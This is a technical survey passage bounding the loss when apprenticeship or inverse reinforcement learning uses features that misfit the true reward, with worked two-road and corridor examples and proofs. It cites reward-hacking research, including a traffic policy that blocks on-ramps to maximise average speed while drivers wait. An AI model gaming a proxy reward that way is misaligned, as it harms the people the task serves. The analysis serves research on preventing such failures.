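Even this small difference disappears if rewards and features may depend on the action, as Abbeel and Ng allow in a footnote. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, which have the same feature value but rewards of c and −c. Always taking the first action has value 10 and always taking the second has value −10, so the loss is exactly 20. Any bound with a constant smaller than 2/(1−γ) must therefore use more information about the problem than the size of the residual.

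The Abbeel-Ng loop can return a policy that takes road B, because every policy in this problem has a feature total of 99. The loop starts from an arbitrary policy, finds at its first check that no weights separate that policy from the expert, and returns the starting policy. If that policy takes road B, the learner loses 19.8, and if it tosses a fair coin at the fork, the learner loses 9.9 on average. Asking a person to choose among the collected policies helped in the driving example, but it can't help here because the loop collects only one policy.

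No algorithm can solve this problem using the feature totals alone. Suppose the two roads swapped rewards and the expert took road B instead. The learner would receive the same total of 99, so it would take road A with the same probability p in both problems. Its expected loss is 19.8(1−p) in the original problem and 19.8p in the swapped one, and at least one of these is 9.9 or more.

The raw demonstrations distinguish the two problems, since a single run shows which road the expert takes, but the learner discards this information when it reduces the run to a feature total. Ho and Ermon (2016) give a similar explanation of such failures in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They show that apprenticeship learning in effect encodes the expert as a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) from the assumed class, then recovers a policy from that encoding. The recovery fails if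 no function in the class explains the expert's behaviour well. They add that linear classes are often too restrictive to contain such a function unless the designer chooses the features very carefully.

A weight of zero gives the smallest worst-case residual, but a designer who could check the fit against some true rewards might prefer the weight w = c. This weight fits the fork and road A perfectly, so the residual is zero in every state the expert visits, but it is −2c on road B. The learner still loses 19.8, because changing w changes neither the policies nor the true reward. When the value gap is split into a feature part and a residual part, the whole loss now comes from the residual on the learner's 99 discounted visits to road B, at 0.2 each. The bound is 2 × 0.2 × 100 = 40, twice the bound for a weight of zero. The tighter error term in Brown and colleagues' derivation uses the difference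 between the residual's highest and lowest values, so it is 20 for both weights.

A designer therefore cannot validate a feature list on the expert's demonstrations, even if someone labels every demonstrated state with its true reward. Validation requires checking how well the features predict the reward in states the expert avoids, and the demonstrations contain no data about those states.

Irreversible choices are a standard way to make an early mistake affect the rest of a run. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses one to show that the loss can grow in proportion to the length of a run even when the assumed class contains the true reward. In its CLIFF problem, a wrong first action incurs a penalty of 1 and leads to an absorbing state with a penalty of 1 at every remaining step. A learner that makes this mistake with probability 0.01 falls short of a perfect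 expert by an average of 0.01 per step, which is 1 unit over 100 steps and 10 over 1,000. More accurate matching would reduce that loss. In the two-roads example, the match is already exact, so only better features, or a method that uses more than the totals, can help.

### A corridor with one visible cell

A large loss does not require an irreversible choice. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe a corridor of five cells in a row. The agent starts in a cell drawn at random, each with equal probability, and moves one cell left or right at every step. At either end it can only turn back. The true rewards, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. (Haug and colleagues rescale them so that the weight vector has length 1. This would divide every value below by about 1.58 and leave the comparisons unchanged.)

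The expert, whom Haug and colleagues call the teacher, knows which cell is which. The learner has a single feature, which is 1 in the middle cell and 0 in the other four. The best policy moves right to cell 5, then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image moves left to cell 1, then alternates between cells 1 and 2. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits are as follows.

| Cell | Reward | Visits, best policy | Visits, mirror image |
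|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 4.31 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 4.57 |
| 3 (visible) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.57 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.31 | 0.20 |
| Value | | 6.20 | −6.20 |

The learner sees only the middle row. Under the best policy, an agent that starts in cell 3 is there once, at step zero, which counts 1. An agent from cell 2 passes through cell 3 one step later, which counts 0.9, and an agent from cell 1 does so two steps later, which counts 0.81. Agents from cells 4 and 5 never pass through it. The average over the five starting cells is 2.71/5 = 0.542. The mirror-image policy has the same average, with the contributions coming from cells 3, 4 and 5. Haug and colleagues note that it is the only other deterministic policy that matches.

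Multiplying visits by rewards gives values of 6.20 and −6.20, so a learner that chooses the mirror-image policy loses 12.41. No weight on the middle cell changes the residuals of −1 and 1 at the two ends. The representation error is therefore 1 and the bound is 20, so the loss is 62 per cent of the bound. The loss is smaller than the bound because the residuals in cells 2 and 4 are only half the maximum size, and because the two policies visit some of the same cells before they reach opposite ends.

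The learner's policy has the lowest value possible in the corridor, even though its loss is this far below the bound. Reflecting the corridor reverses the sign of every reward, so the mirror image of the best policy is the worst policy. Matching the feature totals exactly therefore still allows the full range of values possible in the corridor.

The loop would not necessarily return the worst policy. Suppose it starts from a policy that stays as close as possible to the middle cell, making 4.65 discounted visits there. The first weight is then negative, and the planner returns a policy that avoids the cell but still makes 0.2 visits, because one run in five starts there. A mixture of about 92 per cent of the second policy and 8 per cent of the first matches the expert's 0.542. The planner rates left and right equally for an agent leaving cell 3. Depending on how it breaks such ties, the mixture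 is worth between −1.39 and 1.39, so the learner loses between 4.8 and 7.6. That is much less than 12.41, but it ranges from most of the expert's value to more than all of it.

Haug and colleagues use the corridor mainly to show that a teacher who knows the learner sees only the middle cell can protect the learner by demonstrating a worse policy. This policy moves to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, and it is worth only 2.09. The one other deterministic policy with the same feature total alternates between cells 2 and 3 and is worth −2.09. The worst outcome for a learner that matches the total therefore improves from −6.20 to −2.09.

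The loss is limited here because the feature total is extreme. No policy can make more than 4.65 discounted visits to the middle cell, so a learner that matches this total must return there at every opportunity and can choose only which side to step out on. A total of 0.542 constrains the learner far less. The lowest possible total, 0.2, limits the loss even more than the highest. A teacher achieves it by heading for the nearer end of the corridor, turning right when starting from cell 3. This policy is worth 1.33, and no policy with the same total is worth less than −1.33.

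| Demonstrated policy | Its value | Lowest value of a matched policy |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the right-hand end | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Stay near the middle, on the right | 2.09 | −2.09 |
| Go to the nearer end | 1.33 | −1.33 |

These lowest values hold for randomised policies too. Any policy and its mirror image have the same feature total and values that add up to zero, so no demonstration can guarantee the learner a value above zero. A learner that picks one of the two with equal probability averages zero whichever policy the teacher shows. Showing the poorer policy only narrows the spread of possible values, and it removes the chance of reaching 6.20. This choice suits a teacher who cares about the worst case and knows what the learner cannot see.

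The learner cannot detect this problem from the information it has. If it assumes that the middle cell carries a positive reward, alternating between cells 3 and 4 and alternating between cells 2 and 3 both look optimal to it, though one has a positive true value and the other a negative one. Haug and colleagues call their measure of this kind of blind spot the teaching risk, and in the corridor it takes its largest possible value, 1.

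Even when the features fully capture the reward, a demonstration that earns less can produce a better learner. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in a grid where collecting a star earns 1.0 and collecting a plus sign earns 0.9. Both are among the learner's features, so the reward is realizable. But the learner also has a constraint on how often it may come near certain green cells, which prevents it from copying an expert who goes to the nearest star and stays there. It picks the permitted policy whose feature totals are closest to the expert's, even though another permitted policy would earn more. A teacher who demonstrated that other policy would have produced a better learner. The loss here comes from imperfect matching, which the older part of the bound, ‖w‖₂δ, already covers, whereas in the corridor example the learner matches perfectly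 and the residual accounts for the entire loss.

### A feature with the wrong sign

In the driving example, a wrong sign led MWAL, Syed and Schapire's algorithm, to a poor policy even though the features described the reward completely. A more extreme example needs only one state, two actions and one feature, which is 0 for waiting and 1 for going. The designer believes that going is good, but the true reward is minus the feature, so waiting earns 0 and going earns −1. The expert always waits, so its feature total and value are both 0.

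With a single feature, the only weight MWAL allows is w = 1, so the planner returns the policy that always goes. With γ = 0.99, its feature total is 100, and the game value v* is 100 − 0 = 100. The policy's true value is −100, but a designer who trusted the sign would conclude that the learner beats the expert by 100 units.

The learner's value of −100 is consistent with Syed and Schapire's theorem, which guarantees a much lower value. The only permitted weight assigns a reward of 1 to going, but the true reward is −1, so the representation error is 2 and the error term is 2 × 2 × 100 = 400. The guaranteed value is then 0 + 100 − 400 = −300. If the error term instead uses the difference between the highest and lowest residuals (0 and −2), it is 200, and the guaranteed value is 0 + 100 − 200 = −100, which equals the learner's value.

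Feature matching would lose nothing here, because the only way to match a feature total of 0 is to wait.

In this example, the demonstrations do not affect the policy that MWAL returns. They are used only to calculate v*. Similarly, in Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, MWAL produced the same speed, collision rate and off-road rate from a bad driver's demonstrations as it did from no demonstrations. Ignoring the driver was correct because the designers had the signs right. If collisions had been the goal, as they were for one of the drivers that Abbeel and Ng imitated, ignoring the driver would have been a complete failure.

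A large game value can therefore mean either that the expert is poor or that the designer has the sign of a feature wrong. MWAL always proceeds as if the expert is poor. An expert who passes up 100 units of supposed reward is some evidence that a sign is wrong. A designer who computes a surprisingly large v* would do well to check which features produce it before trusting the improvement.

### How large is "arbitrarily large"?

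The claim that a misspecified reward can cause an arbitrarily large loss has several possible meanings, and it is true under only some of them.

The simplest way to make the loss arbitrarily large is to allow unbounded rewards. In the two-road example, the loss is 2cγ/(1−γ), which increases in proportion to c. The residual does too, so the loss per unit of residual stays at 198 for γ = 0.99. The usual limit of 1 on the size of rewards prevents the loss from growing without limit in this way.

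Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that the loss can also be unbounded in a different problem, where a robot optimises an incomplete list of the attributes a person cares about. All attributes compete for limited resources. If the process converges, the robot has driven every omitted attribute to its minimum. Under a condition on the person's preferences and the resource limits, the person's utility falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

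One of their own illustrations shows how heavily the result depends on the proviso. A content recommender affects four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being). Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. The best outcome is then 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises the sum of the first two attributes reaches about 7.07 of each, for a utility of 14.1. Omitting the other two therefore lowers utility by 5.9. The floor prevents a larger loss, as the limit on rewards does in apprenticeship learning.

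The loss can also grow without limit while rewards stay bounded, if the horizon grows. If c = η on the two roads and γ = 1 − η², the loss is 2η(1−η²)/η² = 2/η − 2η, which increases as the residual shrinks.

| Residual η | Discount factor γ | Loss | Loss × (1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.198 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 200 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.999999 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

The first row is the original example. In the rows below it, the features fit progressively better but the total loss rises a hundredfold, so no constant independent of γ could replace the factor 1/(1−γ) in the bound. The average loss per step, in the last column, still falls towards zero. The third row should therefore worry someone who cares about the total over a long run, but not someone who cares about the average rate of reward.

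Fixing γ rules this out. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in every state can cause a loss of at most 0.2, and the loss goes to zero as the error does. Keeping the loss below 1 requires features that fit the reward to within (1−γ)/2, which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999.

Neither assumption prevents the learner from ending up with the worst available policy, which is road B for any positive c. At c = 0.0001 the loss is only about 0.02, but that is the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. The relative size of the loss depends on the baseline. Suppose both roads also carry a reward of 0.5 that the feature captures. With c = 0.1, the expert's value is then 59.4 and the learner's is 39.6. The learner gets two thirds of the expert's value when measured from zero, but none of the expert's gain over the worst available policy.

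Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which a seemingly small reward error leads to the worst possible result. Their learner optimises an incorrect reward instead of matching features, and they measure the average reward per step. The learner can travel from a common state, with reward 0, through an intermediate state, with reward −1, to a goal with a large reward M. It then returns to the common state, where it must spend a long time before trying again. It can also stay in the intermediate state. Suppose the learner's reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is M/20 instead of −1. If trips to the goal take long enough, the learner maximises its incorrect average reward by staying in the intermediate state for ever. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest of any policy.

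The error is M/20 + 1, or about a twentieth of the largest reward when M is large. But the agent can collect that reward only rarely. Staying put looks better than making the trips only if the true average reward from the trips is below M/20, so the values of all the available policies lie within a range narrower than the error. The example is consistent with the bound, which allows a per-step loss of up to twice the error.

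## Finer measures of how badly the features fit

The bound 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ) depends only on the largest error in any state and the discount factor. Suppose the features fit the true reward exactly except in one state, where the error is 0.5, and no policy can make more than 0.1 discounted visits to that state. The misfit can then add at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the loss in policy value, but at γ = 0.9 the bound is 10, and it would be 10 even if no policy could reach the state.

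Large errors in rarely visited states are common. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied proxy rewards, which designers use when they cannot write down the true reward. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars influence many human drivers, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but the policy that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, so limits on the largest error do not describe them.

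A finer measure needs more information about the problem. Teaching risk uses the geometry of the features, while the expert-weighted error uses how often the expert visits each state.

### Teaching risk

Suppose the true reward is w*·φ(s), where φ is a complete list of features and ‖w*‖₂ = 1, but the learner observes only Aφ(s) for some fixed matrix A. The matrix might delete features, add several together or change their units. Its kernel is the set of vectors v with Av = 0. If two policies' feature expectations differ by a vector in the kernel, the learner cannot tell the policies apart.

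Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

ρ = max of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1.

ρ is the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the learner is missing a single feature, ρ is the absolute value of that feature's weight. Combining features can be much less harmful than omitting one. With true weights (0.6, 0.8), a learner given only the sum of the two features has a kernel along (1, −1), and ρ is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14, compared with 0.8 if the second feature were missing. The sum does nearly as well as the separate features because the true weights are nearly equal.

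Their main theorem covers a learner that matches the expert in its own features to within δ, so that ‖A(μ_E − μ(π))‖₂ < δ. It states that

V(π_E) − V(π) < δ/σ(A) + ρ · diam μ(Π).

Here diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the full feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of a vector perpendicular to its kernel. The proof splits the mismatch into a part the learner can observe and a part it cannot.

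1. Let d = μ_E − μ(π), so that the policy loss is w*·d. Write d = u + v, with v in the kernel and u perpendicular to it.
2. Since Av = 0, Au equals Ad, which is shorter than δ. By the definition of σ(A), u is then shorter than δ/σ(A). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and ‖w*‖₂ = 1 give w*·u < δ/σ(A).
3. By the definition of ρ, w*·v ≤ ρ‖v‖₂. The vector v is a projection of d, so it is no longer than d, and d is no longer than the diameter. Hence w*·v ≤ ρ · diam μ(Π). Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

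Step 2 can be improved slightly by multiplying the first term by √(1−ρ²). This is the length of the visible part of w*, the only part that contributes to w*·u.

A low teaching risk ρ is reassuring only if σ(A) isn't tiny. Recording a feature in units that shrink its values can lower σ(A), which is the scale problem already described for the term ‖w‖₂δ. Near-duplicate features can also lower it. Suppose the learner has two sensors, one reading f₁ and the other f₁ + 0.01f₂. In principle it can recover both features, so ρ = 0. But σ(A) is about 0.007, and a match to within δ = 1 allows a loss of up to 141. If the second sensor stops responding to f₂, and the reward depends on f₂ alone, ρ jumps from 0 to 1.

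γ does not appear in the theorem, but the horizon still affects the bound through the diameter, because feature expectations are discounted totals. If every state has its own indicator feature, the feature expectations are the occupancies, and the distance between any two of them is at most √2/(1−γ). This limit is 14.1 at γ = 0.9 and 141 at γ = 0.99.

### The two bounds in the corridor

In the five-cell corridor, where the learner sees only the middle cell, rescaling the weights to length 1 reduces the loss from 12.41 to 7.85. The middle cell has a true weight of zero, so the whole weight vector is hidden from the learner and ρ = 1. The learner matches exactly, so δ = 0.

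| Quantity | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Actual loss | 7.85 |
| Teaching risk × exact diameter | 8.30 |
| Largest error × largest possible difference in visits | 10.5 |
| Largest-error bound, 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ) | 12.6 |
| Teaching risk × √2/(1−γ) | 14.1 |

The better bound depends on how much one knows about the dynamics. The figure of 14.1 allows for policies that spend all their time in a single cell, but in the corridor the agent must move at every step. The exact diameter accounts for this. It is easy to find here because the corridor has only eight deterministic policies, and the greatest distance is always between two of them. In a large problem, finding the diameter means maximising a convex function over all pairs of policies, which is generally intractable, so the designer may have to use the cruder figure.

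When each state has its own indicator, the teaching-risk bound with the cruder figure is never smaller than the tighter largest-error bound from Brown and colleagues' derivation. The residual in each state is then one coordinate of the hidden weight vector, which has length ρ, so two residuals can differ by at most √2ρ. The largest-error bound divides the difference between the highest and lowest residuals by 1−γ, so it is at most √2ρ/(1−γ), which is the cruder teaching-risk bound. It can be far smaller: if γ is 0.9 and the hidden reward is 0.1 in fifty states and −0.1 in fifty others, ρ is 1 and the cruder teaching-risk bound is 14.1, but the largest-error bound is 2.

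A hidden feature's weight raises the teaching risk ρ even when missing the feature causes no loss in policy value. For example, a feature with the same value in every state adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

The measure is more useful for deciding which feature to add. In the corridor, showing the learner cell 5 as well reduces ρ from 1 to 0.77. Adding instead a single feature that is 1 in cell 5 and −1 in cell 1 reduces ρ to 0.45, and the bound with the exact diameter falls from 8.3 to 3.7. Haug and colleagues use this idea in a teaching algorithm, where the teacher repeatedly adds the available feature that lowers ρ the most. To do this, the teacher must know w*, which the learner is assumed not to know.

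### Weighting the error by the expert's visits

Teaching risk still ignores where the expert goes. To bring that in, divide each occupancy by its total, so that p(s) = (1−γ)x(s) is the share of discounted visits that a policy pays to state s. The residual part of the policy loss is then

1/(1−γ) · Σ (p_E(s) − p_π(s)) ε(s).

Let ε̄ be the residual's average over the expert's visits. Both sets of shares sum to 1, so replacing ε(s) with ε(s) − ε̄ leaves the sum unchanged. Multiplying and dividing each term by √p_E(s) and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

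Σ √p_E(s) (ε(s) − ε̄) · (p_E(s) − p_π(s))/√p_E(s) ≤ sd_E(ε) · √χ².

The first factor is the standard deviation of the residual over the expert's visits. The second is the square root of the chi-squared divergence of the learner's visits from the expert's,

χ² = Σ (p_π(s) − p_E(s))² / p_E(s).

Adding the feature part back gives the full bound:

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ ‖w‖₂ δ + sd_E(ε) · √χ² / (1−γ).

The χ² divergence is zero if the two policies visit each state in the same proportion. It grows quickly when the learner spends much of its time in states the expert rarely visits. A state that accounts for 1 per cent of the expert's visits and half of the learner's contributes 0.49²/0.01, or about 24. If the learner visits a state that the expert never visits, the divergence is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss.

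For the mirror-image policy in the corridor, √χ² is 3.72. The best weight for the middle cell leaves a residual with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the bound is 9.6. It lies between the exact-diameter bound and the standard largest-error bound but, unlike them, depends on which matching policy the learner chooses.

Work on proxy rewards has arrived at the same kind of bound. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Their theorem guarantees a new policy a gain in true reward that depends on its gain in proxy reward, minus a penalty for diverging from the base policy. To apply it here, take the expert as the base policy and the fitted reward w·φ as the proxy. A learner that matches the features exactly has no gain or loss in proxy reward, so only the penalty remains:

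V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ σ_R/(1−γ) · √(1−r²)/r · √χ²,

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the true reward over the expert's visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a sharper version. With matched features, it removes the division by r. In the corridor the best proxy has a correlation of only 0.34, and the bound falls from about 28 to 9.6. The second figure is the same as before because the best least-squares fit leaves a residual with a standard deviation of exactly σ_R√(1−r²).

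Both groups use the divergence as a penalty during training to keep the learner near the base policy. They estimate it with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' visits apart. This estimate can be too low. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited regions the base policy rarely or never reached, and they traced this to an undertrained classifier.

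### Small average error and large loss

Feature matching does not control the χ² divergence, because it fixes only k totals and the divergence depends on the share of every state. In the two-roads example from the previous section, with γ = 0.99 and rewards of 0.1 per step on the quiet road A and −0.1 on the noisy road B, suppose the expert now takes road B in a fraction q of runs. A learner that always takes road B still matches the expert's total of 99 exactly.

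| Expert's share of runs on road B (q) | Standard deviation of the residual | √χ² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 3.0 | 17.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 99.5 | 19.8 |

The bound equals the loss in every row, so its constant cannot be improved. From the first row to the last, the fit on the expert's visits improves thirtyfold, but the loss increases.

Observing rewards directly doesn't remove the difficulty. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study one-step problems in which a learner receives past choices together with noisy rewards, and must then choose an action for each new situation. Let e be the smallest root-mean-square error that any reward function in the learner's class achieves on the distribution that produced the data. Let C measure how poorly the data cover the actions that matter. For every learner, they prove, some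 true reward makes the expected shortfall from the best policy at least

1/48 · (e√C + a term that shrinks with more data).

The construction has two actions, and the policy that collected the data takes the second with probability 1/C. The features misfit only for the second action, and only in half of the situations, where that action may be slightly better or slightly worse than the first. There are so many of these situations that no learner can work out in which ones the second action is better. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of e = 0.01 and C = 100 gives e√C = 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.001 still gives 0.1 if C is 10,000.

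The number of situations in the construction grows with the amount of data, so the theorem does not rule out success on one fixed problem as data accumulate. The largest-error bounds also still hold. In these examples the largest error is e√(2C), or 0.14 in both cases, and the part of the guaranteed shortfall due to the misfit is proportional to it. Lee and colleagues point this out. Although the largest error may be a crude measure, knowing that it is small gives a designer a guarantee that a small average error gives only with good coverage.

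### Whether demonstrations reveal the misfit

The misfit might be visible in the demonstrations. An expert pursuing something the features leave out would presumably look like a poor optimiser of any reward the features can express.

Haug and colleagues support this hope with a proposition that if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal for every reward the learner can express. (This has to exclude the all-zero weight vector, for which every policy is optimal.) Their argument is geometric. The optimal policy's feature expectations lie on the boundary of the set μ(Π) of all achievable feature expectations, and w* is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. If part of w* is hidden from the learner, one can move from the boundary into the interior along a direction the learner cannot see. The learner cannot distinguish the new point from the old one, but because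 the new point is in the interior, another achievable point has a higher value under any reward the learner can express.

The argument assumes that μ(Π) has an interior and a smooth boundary, but a finite decision process gives a polytope with corners. A policy at a corner is optimal for a range of weight vectors, so it can remain optimal when the hidden part of w* is removed. With one indicator per state, μ(Π) has no interior, because the totals always sum to 1/(1−γ).

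The corridor gives a counterexample if its rewards are 0, −0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 from left to right, γ = 0.9, and the learner again sees only the middle cell. The best policy goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, which is worth 6.75. It makes 4.65 discounted visits to the middle cell, the most that any policy can, so it looks optimal to a learner that gives the cell a positive weight. Yet the teaching risk, after rescaling the weights to length 1, is 0.58. The policy that alternates between cells 2 and 3 makes the same number of discounted visits to the middle cell, so it looks just as good to the learner, but it is worth only 2.56. The learner can therefore lose more than half of the expert's value even when the expert is optimal and looks optimal to the learner.

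A second theorem by Haug and colleagues survives in finite problems. For ρ < 1, it says that some weight vector of length 1 on the learner's features makes a truly optimal expert fall short of the best policy by at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1−ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The proof starts from the fact that no policy beats the expert under w*. The hidden part of w* can account for at most ρ · diam μ(Π) of the expert's lead over any other policy. Under the visible part alone, then, no policy beats the expert by more than that. The visible part has length √(1−ρ²), and expressing it in the learner's features takes a weight vector at least √(1−ρ²)/‖A‖ long. Dividing by this length gives the theorem. Haug and colleagues state the smoothness assumption for both results, but this proof never uses it.

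The theorem can also be used in reverse, to infer from a demonstration that the features miss part of the true reward. Suppose the expert is known to be optimal but falls short by at least m under every weight vector of length 1. Then ρ is at least t/√(1+t²), where t = m/(diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖). In the original corridor, the best policy makes 0.54 visits to the middle cell, against a minimum of 0.2. The shortfall is therefore 0.34 if the learner gives the cell a negative weight, and 4.11 if it gives the cell a positive one. The smaller figure gives ρ ≥ 0.04, when the true value is 1. Because the inequality only bounds ρ from below, it can't show that the risk is small, even when the expert looks perfect.

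It also requires an expert who is known to be optimal, and real experts make mistakes. The careless driver from the first example falls 2.34 short of optimal under a reward that the features express completely. But no policy has a lower speed total than this driver's 5, so a learner that considers only a dislike of speed would wrongly conclude that the driver is optimal.

Suboptimal behaviour can have several explanations. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) treats it as possible evidence of a missing feature. The method models a person as choosing a movement with probability proportional to exp(−β · cost), where β = 0 means random behaviour and a large β means near-perfect optimisation. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the cost weights. If someone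 keeps pushing the robot's arm towards the table, and distance to the table isn't among the features, the estimated β is low for every choice of weights.

A clumsy person would also produce a low β. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the reverse problem, that the robot may explain the input fairly well without the right feature and mistake the misfit for slight noise. They expect this more often with richer sets of hypotheses, and they think the only remedy is much more human input. But in the modified corridor, more demonstrations of the same kind would not lower β, because every action the expert takes is optimal for the middle cell.

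In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note that a clinician's decisions can also look poor only because the dataset omits something the clinician knew at the time. They compute the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal, and their tests of the method include one on intensive-care data. A small change means that missing information could explain the apparent mistakes, but doesn't prove that it does.

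The expert's choices between options that look equally good to the learner also give a clue to how well the features fit. In the modified corridor, the expert always steps right from the middle cell, although the learner's features don't distinguish right from left. Over many runs, such consistency suggests either a hidden reward or a habit, but it doesn't show how much reward is at stake. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes related use of consistency. Features that people reliably optimise vary little between demonstrations, so the robot treats a widely varying feature as poorly specified and asks for demonstrations that address it. The robot can compare variation only in features it measures, so this approach can flag a neglected feature on the designer's list but not one missing from it.

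## The exact worst case, by linear programming duality

The bounds so far can overstate the loss, because each replaces the details of the problem with a summary such as a largest error or a diameter. If the problem is small enough to write down in full, we can use a linear program to compute exactly how far a policy's value can fall below the expert's when the two have the same feature totals. The program's dual shows which parts of the misfit cause the loss.

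### The program and its dual

As in LPAL, the linear program for apprenticeship learning, the unknown is the occupancy x(s,a). *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (2024) traces this way of writing decision problems to several papers of the 1960s. To find the lowest true value among the matched policies,

minimise Σ R*(s,a) x(s,a)

over all x ≥ 0 that satisfy the Bellman flow constraints and the matching constraints Σ φ_i(s,a) x(s,a) = μ_E,i, one for each feature. The worst-case loss L is the expert's value minus this minimum. The learner cannot solve the program, because it does not know R*, but an analyst can solve it for any reward that seems plausible.

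A bound on L takes three steps.

1. Pick any weight vector w, of any size, and let ε = R* − w·φ be the residual. The expert and a matched policy collect the same total of w·φ, so the expert's lead over that policy is the same under ε as under R*.
2. Write V_ε(π) for the expected discounted total of the residual under policy π. The expert's lead over a matched policy cannot exceed its lead over the worst policy of all, matched or not. Call this larger lead D(w) = V_ε(π_E) − min over π of V_ε(π).
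3. Since L is at most D(w) for every w, it is at most the smallest D(w).

Linear programming duality shows that the last bound is exact:

L = min over w of [ V_ε(π_E) − min over π of V_ε(π) ], with ε = R* − w·φ.

To see why, attach a multiplier w_i to each matching constraint and a multiplier u(s) to each flow constraint. The dual program maximises w·μ_E + Σ α(s)u(s), where α(s) is again the probability of starting in s, subject to

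u(s) ≤ ε(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′) for every state and action.

For a fixed w, the largest u that satisfies these inequalities gives, for each state, the lowest value any policy can have from that state under the residual. The dual objective is then w·μ_E + min over π of V_ε(π). The expert's occupancy satisfies the primal constraints and the primal objective is bounded, so the primal program has a solution and the two programs have the same optimal value. Subtracting this value from V(π_E) = w·μ_E + V_ε(π_E) gives the formula.

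This derivation is elementary, and similar ones have been published. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) derives the dual of the apprenticeship game, whose variables are also a value function and a set of weights. The paper assumes that the true cost lies in the learner's class. If the expert is optimal, the dual solutions are exactly the costs in the class that make it optimal. In the formula for L, the weights instead remove as much of the harmful part of R* as the features can express.

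The largest-error bound follows because the values of any two policies under ε differ by at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ). Unlike that bound, D(w) also accounts for the dynamics and the expert's behavior. Computing D(w) for a given w requires evaluating the expert once and solving one ordinary planning problem with the sign of the residual reversed.

### Checking the formula on the two roads and the corridor

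On the two roads, with γ = 0.99 and rewards of 0.1 on road A and −0.1 on road B, a weight w on the single feature leaves residuals of 0.1 − w and −0.1 − w. The expert takes road A and the worst policy takes road B, and each spends 99 discounted steps on its road. So

D(w) = 99(0.1 − w) − 99(−0.1 − w) = 19.8.

The weight cancels, so no choice of w can reduce the worst-case loss. The multipliers u also show where the loss occurs. For w = 0, they equal 10 on road A, −10 on road B and −9.9 at the fork, so choosing road A at the fork is worth 9.9 − (−9.9) = 19.8 more than choosing road B. Every other action the expert takes is no better than the worst policy's choice in the same state.

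In the five-cell corridor, where the learner sees only the middle cell, w = 0 leaves the whole reward as the residual. D(0) is then the difference in value between the expert and the worst policy in the corridor, about 12.4. The mirror-image policy matches the expert's feature expectations, and its value is lower than the expert's by exactly that amount, so no weight can make D(w) smaller and w = 0 is optimal. A weight of 0.5 is also optimal, but a weight of 2 gives 16.5.

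The weight matters more if the teacher gives the cautious demonstration, which goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. The true value of this policy is 2.09, which is 8.3 more than that of the worst policy in the corridor. A weight of 1 on the middle cell lowers D(w) to 4.2. The residual now gives the middle cell a penalty of 1, and one of the worst policies under it alternates between cells 2 and 3. That policy matches the demonstration, so 4.2 is the exact worst-case loss.

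### When the match is only approximate

Suppose instead that the learner's feature expectations lie within δ of the expert's. The worst-case loss becomes

L(δ) = min over w of [ δ‖w‖ + D(w) ].

The norm ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that measures the mismatch, meaning the largest value of w·d over all mismatches d of size 1. For Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of w. If each total must separately be within δ, it is the sum of the absolute weights, and the problem remains a linear program. The upper bound follows from splitting the value gap as before, with D(w) as the residual part. A standard minimax theorem gives equality, because the set of occupancies is closed, bounded and convex.

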